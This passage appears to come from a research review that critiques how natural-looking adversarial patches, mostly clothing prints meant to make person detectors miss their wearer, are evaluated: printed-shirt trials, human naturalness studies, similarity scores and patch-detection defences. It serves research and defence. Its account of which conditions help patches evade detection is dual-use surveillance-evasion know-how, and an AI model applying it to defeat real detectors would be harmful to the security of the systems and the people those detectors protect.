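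Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *REAP*, make the same criticism of digital tests for road signs, arguing that the results can mislead if the tests ignore a sign's pose, its location and the lighting. They built a benchmark that renders each patch to match the sign in the photograph. People bend, turn and fold their arms, so there is no reason to think they are easier to simulate than signs.

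### What a fair comparison needs

The simplest improvement would be to run every patch through one test, with the same copy of each detector and the same image size, labels and patch scale. Patches are small image files, so this would take little work once their creators have released them. A shared test would have exposed the YOLOv4-tiny problem immediately.

The test should include an unoptimised picture from the same prompt as well as a grey square, to show how much of the drop comes from having any picture there. PG-ECAP's tests have no unoptimised leaf pattern, so they can't show how much the search added to the effect of ordinary leaves.

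White-box and transfer scores should be in separate tables that name the detector each patch was trained against. Natural-looking patches should also be compared with a garish patch, such as that of Thys and colleagues, optimised against the same detector, because the difference in scores measures how much effectiveness is lost by making a patch look natural.

Each score should come from several searches. Hu and colleagues say that they optimised their patches further for better performance, and Lin and colleagues describe their results as the best available, so the published figures are probably better than a typical run would give. Scores also vary with the subject of the patch. On YOLOv4-tiny, NAP's peacock scored 25.16 and its dog scored 8.67. The TriPatch paper reports similar results from four random seeds, but a diffusion search may depend more on its starting noise. Reporting the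 spread across five or ten patches per setting would show whether a lead of 1.6 points is more than chance variation.

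## How well the patches work when printed

In a digital test, the detector receives the patch directly from its file, resized and perhaps randomly altered. Researchers usually draw these alterations from the same list they used during the search, so a low score shows that the patch works under conditions they anticipated. The printer, the cloth, the distance to the camera and the light can also weaken a printed patch, and a digital score doesn't measure by how much.

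### From the file to the camera

Ink on cloth reproduces fewer colours than a screen, and the weave blurs fine detail. Thys and colleagues therefore penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce. PG-ECAP has no such penalty, although its leaf greens are probably easier to print than the vivid colours of early patches.

Cloth also stretches and folds as the wearer moves. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes one way to prepare for this, the thin plate spline, which moves a few control points on the picture and smoothly bends everything between them, so that the search includes many distorted versions of the pattern. In Hu and colleagues' digital tests, simulated creases weakened a NAP patch by only about 4 points. Real clothing may weaken a patch more, because a deep fold can hide a whole strip of the pattern. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level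 Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) reports that patch attacks typically weaken as clothing deforms and over long periods of movement. Li and colleagues do not say whether the random changes in their search included creases.

Distance and angle determine how many pixels the pattern occupies. Suppose a camera has a horizontal field of view $\varphi$, and the detector shrinks its picture to $W$ pixels across. A patch of width $w$ at distance $d$, turned away from the camera by an angle $\theta$, is then about

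$$n=\frac{W\,w\cos\theta}{2\,d\tan(\varphi/2)}$$

pixels wide. For a 40 cm patch, a 60-degree field of view and the usual 416 pixels, that gives 72 pixels at 2 metres, 29 at 5 metres and 14 at 10 metres. At 5 metres, each pixel blends an area of about 18 by 18 pixels from a 512-pixel patch, so any fine detail that the attack relied on is gone. Turning the patch by 60 degrees halves its width again.

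Digital tests cover some of this, because people in the INRIA photographs stand at various distances and the test scales the pasted patch to match their size in the image. But the standard test never turns the patch away from the camera.

Lighting is harder to simulate. A camera records roughly the light that falls on the cloth multiplied by the fraction the ink reflects. Dimmer light darkens the whole pattern evenly, much like the random brightness changes in EOT. But a shadow across the chest adds an edge that isn't in the pattern, and a coloured lamp changes some of the pattern's colours more than others.

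### The leaf-green shirt

For PG-ECAP's physical test, Li and colleagues took the leaf patch that they had optimised against YOLOv5 and used FAB3D, a clothing design tool, to tile it over a long-sleeved shirt. They filmed the shirt in four places and four postures: from the front, from the back, from the side and waving. Each posture lasted 30 seconds, and they took 10 frames per second, for 300 frames per posture. The table gives the share of frames in which the wearer evaded YOLOv5, averaged over the four postures:

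| Scene | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
| Lobby | 95.59% |
| Hallway | 93.41% |
| Woodland | 92.75% |
| Lawn | 94.79% |
| Average | 94.14% |

The clips were probably not all exactly 300 frames long. Four clips of 300 frames couldn't give the lawn's 94.79%, because 1,137 successes would be 94.75% and 1,138 would be 94.83%. The discrepancy is too small to affect the result.

This is a strong effect on the detector the patch was made for. It is also more convincing evidence than a few photographs, because the frames include moments when the wearer moved or the cloth shifted. However, we can infer little from it about other detectors. In digital transfer tests, the YOLOv5 patch was much weaker on YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, and Li and colleagues report no physical test on either.

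### 4,800 frames from 16 clips

The test has 300 frames for each of sixteen postures and places, or 4,800 in total, but neighbouring frames are only a tenth of a second apart. The wearer, the light and the background hardly change in that time, so if the detector misses the wearer in one frame, it will usually miss the wearer in the next. Counting each frame as a separate trial makes the result look more precise than it is.

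Survey statisticians correct for this kind of repetition with the correlation $\rho$ between results from the same group, here two frames from the same clip. The 4,800 frames then carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{4800}{1+299\rho}$$

independent ones. Li and colleagues do not publish results for single frames, so $\rho$ is unknown. The table shows how much it matters for a success rate of 94.14%:

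| Correlation within a clip | Equivalent independent frames | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,800 | 0.3 points |
| 0.1 | 155 | 1.9 points |
| 0.5 | 32 | 4.2 points |
| 1 | 16 | 5.9 points |

The averages for the four scenes are within 3 points of one another, which suggests that the location made little difference. But each average combines the same four postures, and the rates for individual postures could differ widely. The woodland average of 92.75%, for example, could come from four clips with similar rates, or from three at 100% and one at 71%. The side view is the most likely to have a low rate, but Li and colleagues do not report its rate separately.

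All 16 clips show the same pattern, so more frames would not show how much the result would change with a new search from different starting noise. Many short clips with different people, distances and shirts would be a better use of the same filming time.

The share of frames also doesn't show how the detections are spread over time. YOLOv5 missed the wearer in 94.14% of frames, so it detected them in about 18 frames of an average clip, or 1.8 seconds out of 30. A system that saves every frame in which it detects a person would probably have recorded the wearer, but one that requires detections in several consecutive frames might not have if those 18 frames were scattered.

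### What the pattern contributed

In the digital test, each person has one square patch, but the shirt in the physical test has a full copy on the front, another on the back, and more of the pattern on the remaining cloth. Hu and colleagues' digital tests showed that larger patches are much stronger, so we can't tell from the shirt's 94.14% how well the digital result of 16.00 mAP50 survived printing. The extra coverage may have made up for any strength the pattern lost to printing and folds in the cloth.

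The wearer also evaded detection from the side, where no complete copy of the patch was visible. Li and colleagues suggest that pieces of the pattern are enough to disrupt the detector. This is plausible for leaves, since one piece of foliage looks much like another. Earlier designers of adversarial clothing also made patches that tile, so that some of the pattern would face every camera. The explanation would not work for a dog, whose face might be essential to the attack.

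Measuring the pattern's contribution requires comparing it with other clothing. Li and colleagues included a person in regular clothes but do not report how often YOLOv5 missed that person. Nobody wore a patch made by other methods, so the physical test can't support the paper's claim to outperform them. As in the digital tests, the most informative control would be the unoptimised leaf picture, printed on a second shirt.

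Other teams have used such controls. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) tested clothes meant to hide people from detectors that combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one. Five volunteers, in groups of two to four, wore adversarial, ordinary or randomly patterned clothes, or held a patch made with a competing method. The random pattern is especially useful because it separates the effect of the search for an adversarial pattern from the effect of unusual clothing.

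The *AdvTiles* tests offer some indirect support for PG-ECAP. People wore optimised tiles, AdvCaT camouflage or ordinary camouflage, and the researchers measured success from all around the body. *AdvTiles* reports success rates above 90% at most angles for its own tiles, rates that varied widely by angle for AdvCaT, and almost no effect for ordinary camouflage. If an ordinary leaf print also has almost no effect, most of the leaf shirt's effect came from the search. This is a guess, because the two tests used different patterns and filming conditions.

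### Conditions that the PG-ECAP paper leaves out

Several missing details make it difficult to repeat the test or apply its result elsewhere:

- the distance between the wearer and the camera
- the camera's model, resolution and height
- the light level
- the number of people who wore the shirt
- the detector's confidence threshold
- the success rate for each posture

Distance probably matters most. By the formula above, a patch at 10 metres is a fifth as wide in the picture as one at 2 metres. A rate of 94% would be remarkable at 10 metres, but if it was measured at 2 metres, it would be little evidence of how well the patch works against a camera across a car park.

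The success rate also depends on the detector's confidence threshold. If YOLOv5 gives the wearer a score of 0.4, the attack succeeds at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.25, the default in YOLOv5's own software. Reporting the rate at several thresholds would require no extra filming.

### Printed tests of the other diffusion methods

The other diffusion methods described earlier have physical evidence of quite different kinds:

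| Method | What people wore | Number of people | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG-ECAP | Long-sleeved shirt covered with the pattern | Not stated | Share of video frames |
| DM-NAP | T-shirt with a 40 × 30 cm print | 2 | mAP from video |
| BadPatch | T-shirts in nine designs | 20 | A collection of 1,131 images |
| Diff-NAT | 40 × 40 cm print attached to the person | Not stated | Example pictures |

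Lin and colleagues describe their set-up for DM-NAP more fully than Li and colleagues do. They heat-transferred the patch onto T-shirts and filmed two people moving back and forth and from side to side about two metres from a 720p webcam. YOLOv4-tiny's mAP for those wearing the patch was 23.33% indoors and 22.72% outdoors. Lin and colleagues report that their shirt beat NAP's in both settings.

In the digital test on INRIA photographs, DM-NAP's dog patch for this detector scored 8.45%, so the printed result is about 15 points worse. Printing, movement, the camera and the switch from photographs to video of two people may all have contributed. Hu's NAP patch did far worse than the printed patch when all the simulated changes were applied at once, leaving YOLOv4-tiny at 63.37%. However, the printed test was evidently much easier, because the patch was two metres from a webcam and mostly facing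 it.

The indoor and outdoor scores are nearly the same, which is encouraging, but the test included only two people in a handful of places, too few to determine how light affects the results. It also lacks a baseline, because Lin and colleagues filmed people with and without the patch but calculated the mAP only for those wearing it.

DM-NAP's 23% and PG-ECAP's 94% can't be compared, even by subtracting one of them from 100, because average precision and attack success rate can both be 100% for the same patch. This would happen if every frame contained one person and the detector always drew a correct box with a score of 0.3 and no false alarms. Average precision would be 100% because every box is correct, which would make the attack look useless. But at a threshold of 0.5 the detector would report nobody, so the attack's success rate would also be 100%.

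BadPatch has the broadest set of wearers. Wang and colleagues assembled AdvT-shirt-1K, which they call the first dataset of physical adversarial T-shirts. It contains 1,131 images of 20 participants in nine designs, or about 126 per design. Twenty people vary much more in build and posture than two do, and nine designs let readers check whether success depends on one unusually effective patch.

Wang and colleagues intend the collection for training and testing defences, but other researchers can also use it to measure how printed patches transfer. Because the photographs are fixed, researchers can run any detector on them, including one released years later. They can't do this with PG-ECAP's published averages. However, the photographs can't show what would have happened from two metres further back. Images of the same person in the same shirt are also related in much the same way as frames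 from one clip, so an analysis should group them by person and design.

Diff-NAT has the best digital results of the four on several detectors but the weakest physical evidence. Yan and colleagues attached prints to volunteers and photographed them in various scenes. In the pictures they show, four detectors miss the people wearing Diff-NAT patches but find those wearing NAP or DM-NAP patches. PG-ECAP's test had no such comparison with rival patches. The pictures show that a Diff-NAT patch can work in print, but the paper gives no success rates, and a few chosen pictures can't establish how often the patches fail or whether they work more often than their rivals.

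TriPatch, which optimises pixels without a diffusion model, has the most systematic test of distance and angle. Yan and colleagues printed patches 24 cm square and ran 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle. The patches were most effective at 1 to 1.5 metres. Few surveillance cameras are that close to the people they film, though the TriPatch paper calls these distances moderate. With 20 trials, each success changes the rate by 5 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring combinations mean little.

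### Mapping where a patch works

A single success rate mixes the views in which a patch works with those in which it fails, in proportions that depend on where the researchers put the camera. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, propose measuring the operational envelope instead. If $\theta$ describes a view (distance, direction, camera settings and so on) and $S(\theta)$ is 1 when the attack succeeds there and 0 when it fails, the envelope is

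$$\mathcal{E}=\{\theta : S(\theta)=1\}$$

Filming every combination of distance and angle would take far too long, so they reconstruct the real place on a computer and move a virtual camera through it:

1. Photograph the scene from many sides without a patch, and turn the photographs into a 3D model.
2. Choose one view, called the anchor, and use an existing method to optimise a patch for it.
3. Build that patch into the 3D model.
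4. Render the scene from other positions and run the vision model on each picture.

The 3D model uses Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many soft, coloured blobs that a program can draw quickly from any direction. Step 3 is difficult because only the anchor view shows what the patch should look like. Blobs floating in front of a stop sign could reproduce that view perfectly but look wrong from everywhere else.

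Yuan and Zhang recolour the blobs already on the object's surface, without moving them, and add new ones to show the patch's fine detail. Terms in the loss keep the patch close to its original in the anchor view, the rest of the scene as it was in every view, and the new blobs near a plane fitted to the surface.

To check the method, they printed patches and attached them to seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They photographed each from many positions, about 305 images per object, and rendered the model from the same positions. They also tried the simpler approach of reshaping the flat patch for each view and pasting it onto a picture of the scene. The table gives the success rate of each, in per cent:

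| Distance | Viewing angle | Real photographs | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57 | 50.02 | 58.55 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22 | 57.66 | 31.71 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19 | 59.85 | 0.00 |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71 | 44.47 | 63.74 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96 | 47.19 | 53.40 |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89 | 55.60 | 61.63 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70 | 13.89 | 42.17 |
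| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24 | 8.33 | 34.79 |
| All | All | 45.26 | 51.72 | 45.96 |

Yuan and Zhang measure agreement as 100 minus the difference between the simulated and real success rates. Across all images, AdvScene scores 99.30% and pasting scores 93.54%. Pasting is by far the least accurate in close, oblique views, where the pasted patch succeeded 60% of the time and the real one almost never did. They explain that pasting preserves too much of the patch's front-facing appearance, which a real patch loses when the camera moves to the side.

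The overall agreement overstates the accuracy of both methods, because overestimates in some rows cancel underestimates in others. Averaging the agreement over the eight rows gives 93.7% for AdvScene and 81.0% for pasting. AdvScene is therefore less accurate than the overall figures suggest, but its advantage over pasting is larger.

AdvScene is also unreliable beyond 3 metres, where it overestimates the patch's success rate by 15 to 17 points. Pasting is closer, underestimating the rate by 11 to 12 points. Yuan and Zhang suspect that reconstruction errors matter more when the object occupies few pixels. They restrict their later conclusions to near and medium distances, which is sensible but excludes much of the range of a typical security camera.

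In the real photographs taken at angles over 45 degrees, the printed patches almost always failed within 1 metre but succeeded in 67% of views from 1 to 3 metres, the highest rate in the table. The oblique angle alone can't explain both results. The rows may contain different mixtures of the seven objects, with an effective patch dominating one row and a weak patch dominating another. Results for each object would show whether this is the reason.

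### What widens the range of working views

Yuan and Zhang then applied the method to 59 scenes of single objects and 28 driving scenes, with 2,457 rendered views of each. These tests included hiding attacks on the detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. For such attacks they report the attack gain, which subtracts the failures that occur without a patch:

$$\text{gain}=\text{ASR}_{\text{patch}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{no patch}}$$

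The same subtraction would give a fairer figure for PG-ECAP's shirt, if the rate for the person in regular clothes were available.

The attacks generally worked best near the anchor view and weakened as the camera moved away. Rolling the camera had little effect because it hardly changes the patch's visible area. Larger patches were stronger but still failed at steep angles and some distances. In driving scenes, the range of views that worked was lopsided because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. The two detectors were also vulnerable from different views, so a patch that fools both from the front may fool only one from further along the road.

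In separate tests of attacks that aim for a chosen wrong label, Yuan and Zhang varied how they used EOT to make the patch. Without EOT, patches had almost no effect away from the anchor view. Mild EOT, with rotations of up to 5 degrees, helped slightly. A wider range of changes helped a lot, but widening the range further brought no consistent gain. Most of the benefit came from geometric changes, such as rotation, scale and perspective, and training on blur or camera noise alone achieved almost nothing.

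Penalties for unprintable colours made little difference in these tests, but they may still help when patches are printed. The large-scale tests render the digital patch without printing it, so they leave out the problem the penalties are meant to prevent. The result for blur has a similar limitation, because the simulation does not include motion blur.

These findings may not apply to patches for people. Yuan and Zhang optimise each patch for one view of one object, whereas PG-ECAP and DM-NAP optimise theirs over hundreds of photographs of different people, which should make the patches less dependent on a single view. The check against real photographs also tested whether patches could make an image classifier give a particular wrong label, not whether they could make a detector miss an object.

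Clothing is the larger obstacle. AdvScene covers flat patches on rigid surfaces in mostly static scenes, but not surfaces that bend or changes in light and weather. Its method keeps the patch near a fixed plane, which would not suit a shirt, whose surface changes shape with every step. Testers can still report results the way AdvScene does without the 3D model. They could film a wearer turning through a full circle at marked distances, then give the success rate for each combination of distance and angle, with and without the pattern.

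## Whether people find the patches natural and in keeping with the scene

Makers of natural-looking patches want people to overlook the patches, but they don't always test whether people do. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks. Twenty described their attack as natural or stealthy, and 11 of those included no experiment to support this. Only five tested it on people, and their procedures differed widely.

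Most of the hiding patches discussed so far do have a human study behind them, and so does *Patch of Invisibility* (2023), which searches a GAN without using the detector's gradients. The questions differ, though:

| Patches tested | People | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| PG-ECAP | 10 | How consistent each shirt is with the environment, from 1 to 7 |
| AdvCaT | 93 | How natural the clothes look |
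| CAPGen | Not stated | How natural the patch looks, from 1 to 7 |
| DM-NAP | 114 | Whether the patch is natural or unnatural |
| Diff-NAT | 45 | Which four of 16 patches look most natural |
| *Patch of Invisibility* | 40 | How natural the patch looks |

Only the PG-ECAP study concerns environmental consistency. The others concern naturalness, and none of the six tests whether a passer-by would notice the patch.

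### Nine shirts against one green background

Li and colleagues based their procedure on the AdvCaT study but asked about consistency instead of naturalness. They covered nine shirts with patches from nine methods, each with at least one complete patch on the front. Ten people scored the shirts in random order against a green, natural background. PG-ECAP's leaf shirt averaged 5.56 out of 7, and the runner-up averaged 3.00.

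Ten whole-number scores cannot average 5.56, but nine can (50 divided by 9), so one person's score may be missing. A missing score would hardly affect the result. If individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.2, as in the CAPGen study, each average would have a standard error of about 0.4, and the gap of 2.56 would be far too large to be due to chance.

The setup of the comparison favours PG-ECAP, however. Its prompt asked for leaf-like green colours, and the background was the picture used for the environment in the paper's diagram of the method. Several of the other patches were not designed to match greenery. NAP and DAP imitate animals, for example, and the patch of Thys and colleagues has no particular subject. The comparison with AdvCaT could have been fairer if its palette had been taken from the background.

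The result shows that people think a leaf-green shirt suits a green place better than one with dogs or garish colours. A plain green shirt might have scored just as well, so the result doesn't show that the diffusion model or the alignment losses were needed. All nine shirts were adversarial, so the 5.56 can't be compared with a score for ordinary clothing. No one rated the desert and ocean patches against a desert or a coast.

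### Judging the picture alone

In the DM-NAP study, Lin and colleagues first showed people examples of what they meant by a naturalistic patch, then asked them to label a series of patches natural or unnatural. Participants labeled the DM-NAP patch natural in 69.29% of votes, compared with 14.03% for the GAN method NAP, 2.63% for the patch of Thys and colleagues and 99.99% for a real image.

With 114 voters, the first three percentages correspond to 79, 16 and 3 votes, so the survey probably used a single patch for each method. One vote is worth 0.88 points, so 99.99% presumably means 100%. A different choice of patches could have changed the gap considerably, as the second half of the survey suggests. There, people compared DM-NAP and NAP patches made against the same detector and chose the more natural one. On average, 80.8% preferred DM-NAP, compared with the 50% expected by chance, but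 the share was 93.0% for the YOLOv4 patches and only 64.0% for those made against YOLOv3-tiny and Faster R-CNN.

This is good evidence that the diffusion model makes more natural pictures than the GAN. But the examples may have taught people to look for realistic photographs, so a leaf pattern might score badly even if it suited a woodland scene.

For Diff-NAT, Yan and colleagues asked each person to choose the four most natural patches from a set of 16, so 25% of people would choose any given patch by chance. Of the 45 people, 34 (75.56%) chose their YOLOv3 patch, and all six Diff-NAT patches ranked in the top nine.

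Most of the lead comes from that one patch. The next two patches got 17 votes each and the ninth got 12, while chance would give about 11, with a standard deviation of about 3. The other five Diff-NAT patches averaged between 13.6 and 15.8 votes, depending on which of the top nine places they took, so they were only somewhat more popular than chance would predict. The votes are also relative, since someone who found all 16 patches strange still had to choose four.

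*Patch of Invisibility* compared nine patches, three of its own and three from each of two earlier methods. Its own patches had the highest average score, but three patches per method are too few to tell whether the scores reflect the method or the appeal of particular pictures.

CAPGen takes its colours from photographs of the surroundings, but Li, Liu and colleagues asked people how natural the patches looked, not how consistent they were with the scene. The average ratings were 5.86 for a common texture, 4.64 for a CAPGen patch and 1.73 for the garish patch of Thys and colleagues. To show how well CAPGen patches blend in, Li, Liu and colleagues pasted recoloured ones into photographs of various places and circled them in red. The pictures are persuasive, but the circles show readers where to look. Measuring how long people take to find a patch without a circle would have tested how well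 the patches blend in.

### Does naturalness depend on the surroundings?

The vehicle study by Li, Zhang and colleagues suggests that people may not consider the scene when they rate naturalness, so their ratings may not measure how well a pattern fits it. The researchers used a driving simulator to render 2,688 pictures of cars with one of five kinds of adversarial pattern, an ordinary painted design or no pattern. The 126 participants looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, then rated its naturalness from 1 to 5.

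Distance, viewing angle and lighting all affected the ratings, but the background had no significant effect ($p=0.588$). The study used only two backgrounds, and a pattern that suited one could have cancelled out a pattern that suited the other. Still, the result does not support using naturalness ratings to measure environmental consistency.

In the same study, the UPC attack looked more natural overall than the AdvCam attack, but less natural at some angles and at a distance of 10 metres, so results from a single view can mislead. The unaltered cars averaged only 3.93, compared with 2.77 for the most natural attack. A score is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from the same test.

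The gaze recordings come closer than ratings to measuring whether people notice the pattern, and they don't require asking anyone about it. People rated a picture as less natural when their gaze was more concentrated or rested more on the vehicle, though this correlation doesn't establish that an unnatural pattern attracts people's gaze.

### Spotting a patch when told to look

*IAP* (2025) directly tests whether people can spot patches, though for a different kind of attack, which alters a region of a digital image in a way meant to be too faint to see. The 28 participants, all with a machine-learning background, saw each altered image beside the original and chose whether the left image, the right image, both or neither was adversarial. They picked out the altered image in 4.2% of the IAP pairs and 94.5% of the pairs from a rival method.

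Anyone who looks at the leaf shirt can see the leaves, so the relevant question is whether they find them worth a second look. The participants also knew that some images were adversarial, which a passer-by in a park wouldn't know. The stop-sign surveys don't measure whether a patch draws a second look either, since their question was whether people saw a real sign.

### CLIP similarity and other automatic scores

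Human studies take time, so some researchers use automatic scores. The most common one for diffusion-based patches is CLIP similarity. CLIP has one network, $f$, that turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another, $g$, that does the same for text. The similarity between a patch $P$ and a description $t$ is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$\text{sim}(P,t)=\frac{f(P)\cdot g(t)}{\|f(P)\|\,\|g(t)\|}$$

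For BadPatch, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the reference picture, then scored how similar the finished patch was to that description. The second optimisation run on YOLOv5s lowered this similarity by about 13 points and raised attack success by 4 points.

It is hard to tell how a person would perceive a loss of 13 points. CLIP usually gives a picture and a fitting caption a raw cosine similarity of around 0.3, so the published percentages have probably been rescaled. Wang and colleagues do not compare them with human ratings.

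Lin and colleagues used CLIP to compare the finished patch with the first picture, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a patch looks unnatural. At very high noise levels, DM-NAP's patches lose their original subject and score low, even though a person might find them natural. An unnatural patch may also score high, because a distorted dog may still match the word "dog".

In both uses, the score also doesn't account for where someone will wear the patch. Comparing the patch with a description of the place would not solve this, because a landscape picture could match the word "forest" and still stand out in a real forest.

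Older image measures are no better. Li, Zhang and colleagues compared several of them with their human ratings, using a rank correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On the simulated cars, SSIM, which compares the local structure of two images, reached 0.46 and LPIPS reached 0.11. On 504 real photographs, SSIM fell to 0.36 and LPIPS changed sign, to $-0.27$. A network they trained on their own ratings and gaze data reached 0.75 on the simulated cars but only 0.43 on the real photographs.

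### SeamCam

Karimi Monsefi, Meyarian and colleagues (2026), in *SeamCam*, proposed a measure of camouflage that does take the surroundings into account. They designed it for animals, on the principle that a well-camouflaged animal is hard to locate even for someone who knows what to look for. The calculation has four steps:

1. Give an object detector, Grounding DINO, the picture and the animal's name, and keep up to seven candidate boxes, including ones with low confidence.
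2. Use a segmentation model, SAM-2, to outline the object in each box.
3. Combine the outlines in every possible way, which gives at most 127 combinations, and compare each one with the animal's true outline.
4. Take the best overlap, $D$, and subtract it from 1.

With $\hat M_i$ as the outline from box $i$, $M^*$ as the true outline and $S$ as a set of boxes, the score is

$$\text{SeamCam}=1-\max_{S}\;\text{IoU}\Big(\bigcup_{i\in S}\hat M_i,\;M^*\Big)$$

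A SeamCam score near 1 means that no combination of outlines recovers the animal. To check the measure, Karimi Monsefi and colleagues showed 94 people pairs of pictures and asked which was more camouflaged. SeamCam matched the majority's choice in 78.82% of 2,390 comparisons. CamOT, an earlier measure that compares the animal's appearance with the background's, matched it 54.07% of the time, barely better than chance.

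This is a good result for animals, but applying the measure to a person in an adversarial shirt would be circular. SeamCam uses Grounding DINO in place of the human eye, and a hiding patch is designed to make a detector miss someone whom humans can still see. If the shirt stops Grounding DINO from finding the wearer, there are no boxes, $D$ is zero and the score is a perfect 1, even if the shirt is covered in lurid colours.

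Using a different detector might not help, because patches can transfer from one detector to another. Karimi Monsefi and colleagues tried four combinations of detector and segmentation model, and agreement with people stayed between 77% and 80%. They call the measure "model-relative", since camouflage depends on the observer. But the animals in their images had not been optimised to fool a detector, as patches are.

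It might work better to have the detector target the patch instead of the person, by giving it a phrase such as "printed pattern" and the true outline of the patch. The attack loss lowers the scores for "person", so it does not directly favour hiding the patch itself. Researchers would still need to check the results against human judgements, as they would for the language model that scores placement in MAGIC. A garish patch would be a useful first test, because any measure that rates it as well hidden is unsuitable.

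If a patch search included CLIP or SeamCam in its loss, a good score on that measure would no longer be independent evidence that the patch looks natural. When Karimi Monsefi and colleagues used CamOT to select training examples for an image generator, that generator got the best CamOT score of all the versions they trained, but the version trained with SeamCam produced more realistic pictures.

### A test of environmental consistency

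A proper test would show every patch in every place. Li and colleagues already have leaf, desert and ocean patches, so adding photographs of a wood, a desert and a coast would give nine combinations. Let $r_{ps}$ be the average rating of the patch made for place $p$ when people see it in place $s$, and let $n$ be the number of places. The effect of matching is

$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p}r_{pp}-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{p\neq s}r_{ps}$$

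The existing study can't show whether a high rating means that a shirt suits its setting or just that people like the shirt. Suppose the leaf shirt scored 5.6 in the wood. A score of 5.4 in the desert would mean that people just like the shirt, while a score of 2.5 there would mean that the rating depends on how well the shirt matches the place.

Each place should have several photographs, and each prompt several patches made from different starting noises, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky pair. The wearers should also include people in other clothes:

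- a shirt with the unoptimised picture from the same prompt, to show what the attack costs in appearance
- a plain shirt in the average colour of the place, to show how much colour achieves alone
- an ordinary printed T-shirt, as a baseline for clothing
- a shirt made with colours from photographs of the place, as the strongest rival

Ratings would still not show whether people notice the shirt unprompted. To test this, the researchers could show each participant one photograph of several people for two or three seconds, then ask whether anyone's appearance stood out, without mentioning patches. Each participant can answer only once, because the question reveals what the study is about. The researchers would need about 100 participants per shirt to distinguish a shirt that 10% of people notice from one that 25% notice, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting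 the difference.

After that question, the same participants could compare pairs of photographs and say which wearer they would look at first. The SeamCam study used a similar format and excluded people who failed trials with an obvious answer. "Which would you look at first?" also suits a lobby scene better than "Which is better camouflaged?", because people don't expect hotel guests to be camouflaged.

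The photographs should cover several distances, angles and lighting conditions, and the researchers should run the detectors on the same photographs. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that attacks on cars looked more natural from further away, but a printed patch tends to lose its effect on the detector as it gets smaller in the picture. A shirt with a patch could therefore go unnoticed by people at 10 metres and fool the detector at 2 metres, without doing both at any one distance.

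## Defending detectors against natural-looking patches

Most defences try to find a patch and remove it before the detector runs. Several rely on differences between a garish patch and an ordinary photograph. Local Gradients Smoothing smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Jedi removes areas of high entropy, where the pixel values are hard to predict. Segment and Complete (SAC) uses a trained network to mark the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, then completes the marked shape and removes it.

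Defenses that find patches by their unusual edges and textures have less to detect when a patch looks like an ordinary photograph of a dog. Making these defenses more sensitive would also cause them to remove real dogs, foliage and printed T-shirts from the image.

Lin and colleagues tested SAC on YOLOv2 in 2023, with these mAP scores:

| Patch | YOLOv2 alone | YOLOv2 with SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Garish patch of Thys and colleagues | 2.68 | 24.53 |
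| GAN patch (NAP) | 12.06 | 16.32 |
| DM-NAP | 11.62 | 11.62 |

The unchanged score for DM-NAP suggests that SAC found almost nothing to remove. Lin and colleagues think this is because SAC's network had trained on patches of adversarial noise. But SAC was a weak defence in this test even against the garish patch, which scored 24.53 with SAC applied, on a scale where clean photographs score 100.

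Lin and colleagues later trained SAC further on 10,000 photographs, each containing one of 1,000 diffusion-made patches. They report that this weakened the attack only slightly.

### How far natural patches evade current defences

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, with 11 defences, 11 detectors and 94,000 images. The table gives the average precision for detecting people, so a higher score means a better defence.

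| Defence | Garish patch | GAN patch (NAP) | DM-NAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.89 | 73.48 | 71.23 |
| SAC | 52.37 | 73.47 | 71.42 |
| Ad-YOLO | 57.34 | 75.48 | 72.16 |
| DIFFender | 51.59 | 67.51 | 72.08 |
| NAPGuard | 74.36 | 81.26 | 74.01 |
| NutNet | 72.32 | 80.50 | 81.32 |
| PAD | 68.36 | 83.15 | 84.59 |

Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard train a detector to find patches. DIFFender uses a diffusion model to locate them. NutNet uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, to reject blocks that don't resemble ordinary image content. PAD uses a large segmentation model to find regions that don't belong with their surroundings.

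Natural patches seem to defeat most of these defences, but the natural patches in this test were weak to begin with. DM-NAP left the undefended detectors at 71.23, a higher score than even an unoptimised picture gave in the tests of Lin and colleagues. The defences therefore had little damage to repair. A fairer measure is the share of the lost score that a defence restores:

$$R=\frac{\text{AP}_{\text{defended}}-\text{AP}_{\text{undefended}}}{\text{AP}_{\text{clean}}-\text{AP}_{\text{undefended}}}$$

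Natural patches are harder for some defences, but not all. Assuming a clean score of about 90, SAC restores 33% of the loss from the garish patch but only 1% of the loss from DM-NAP. The share restored falls from 72% to 15% for NAPGuard and from 68% to 54% for NutNet. PAD does slightly better on DM-NAP, restoring 71% of the loss compared with 61% for the garish patch.

Zheng and colleagues compared whole patches using the Fréchet inception distance and found that garish patches resembled one another much more than natural ones did. A defence that has learned what garish patches look like can therefore recognise a new garish patch more easily than a natural one, such as a picture of a dog. Earlier researchers thought natural patches were hard to detect because their fine detail, or high-frequency content, resembles that of their surroundings, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference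 in high-frequency content between natural and garish patches.

### Training a detector on natural patches

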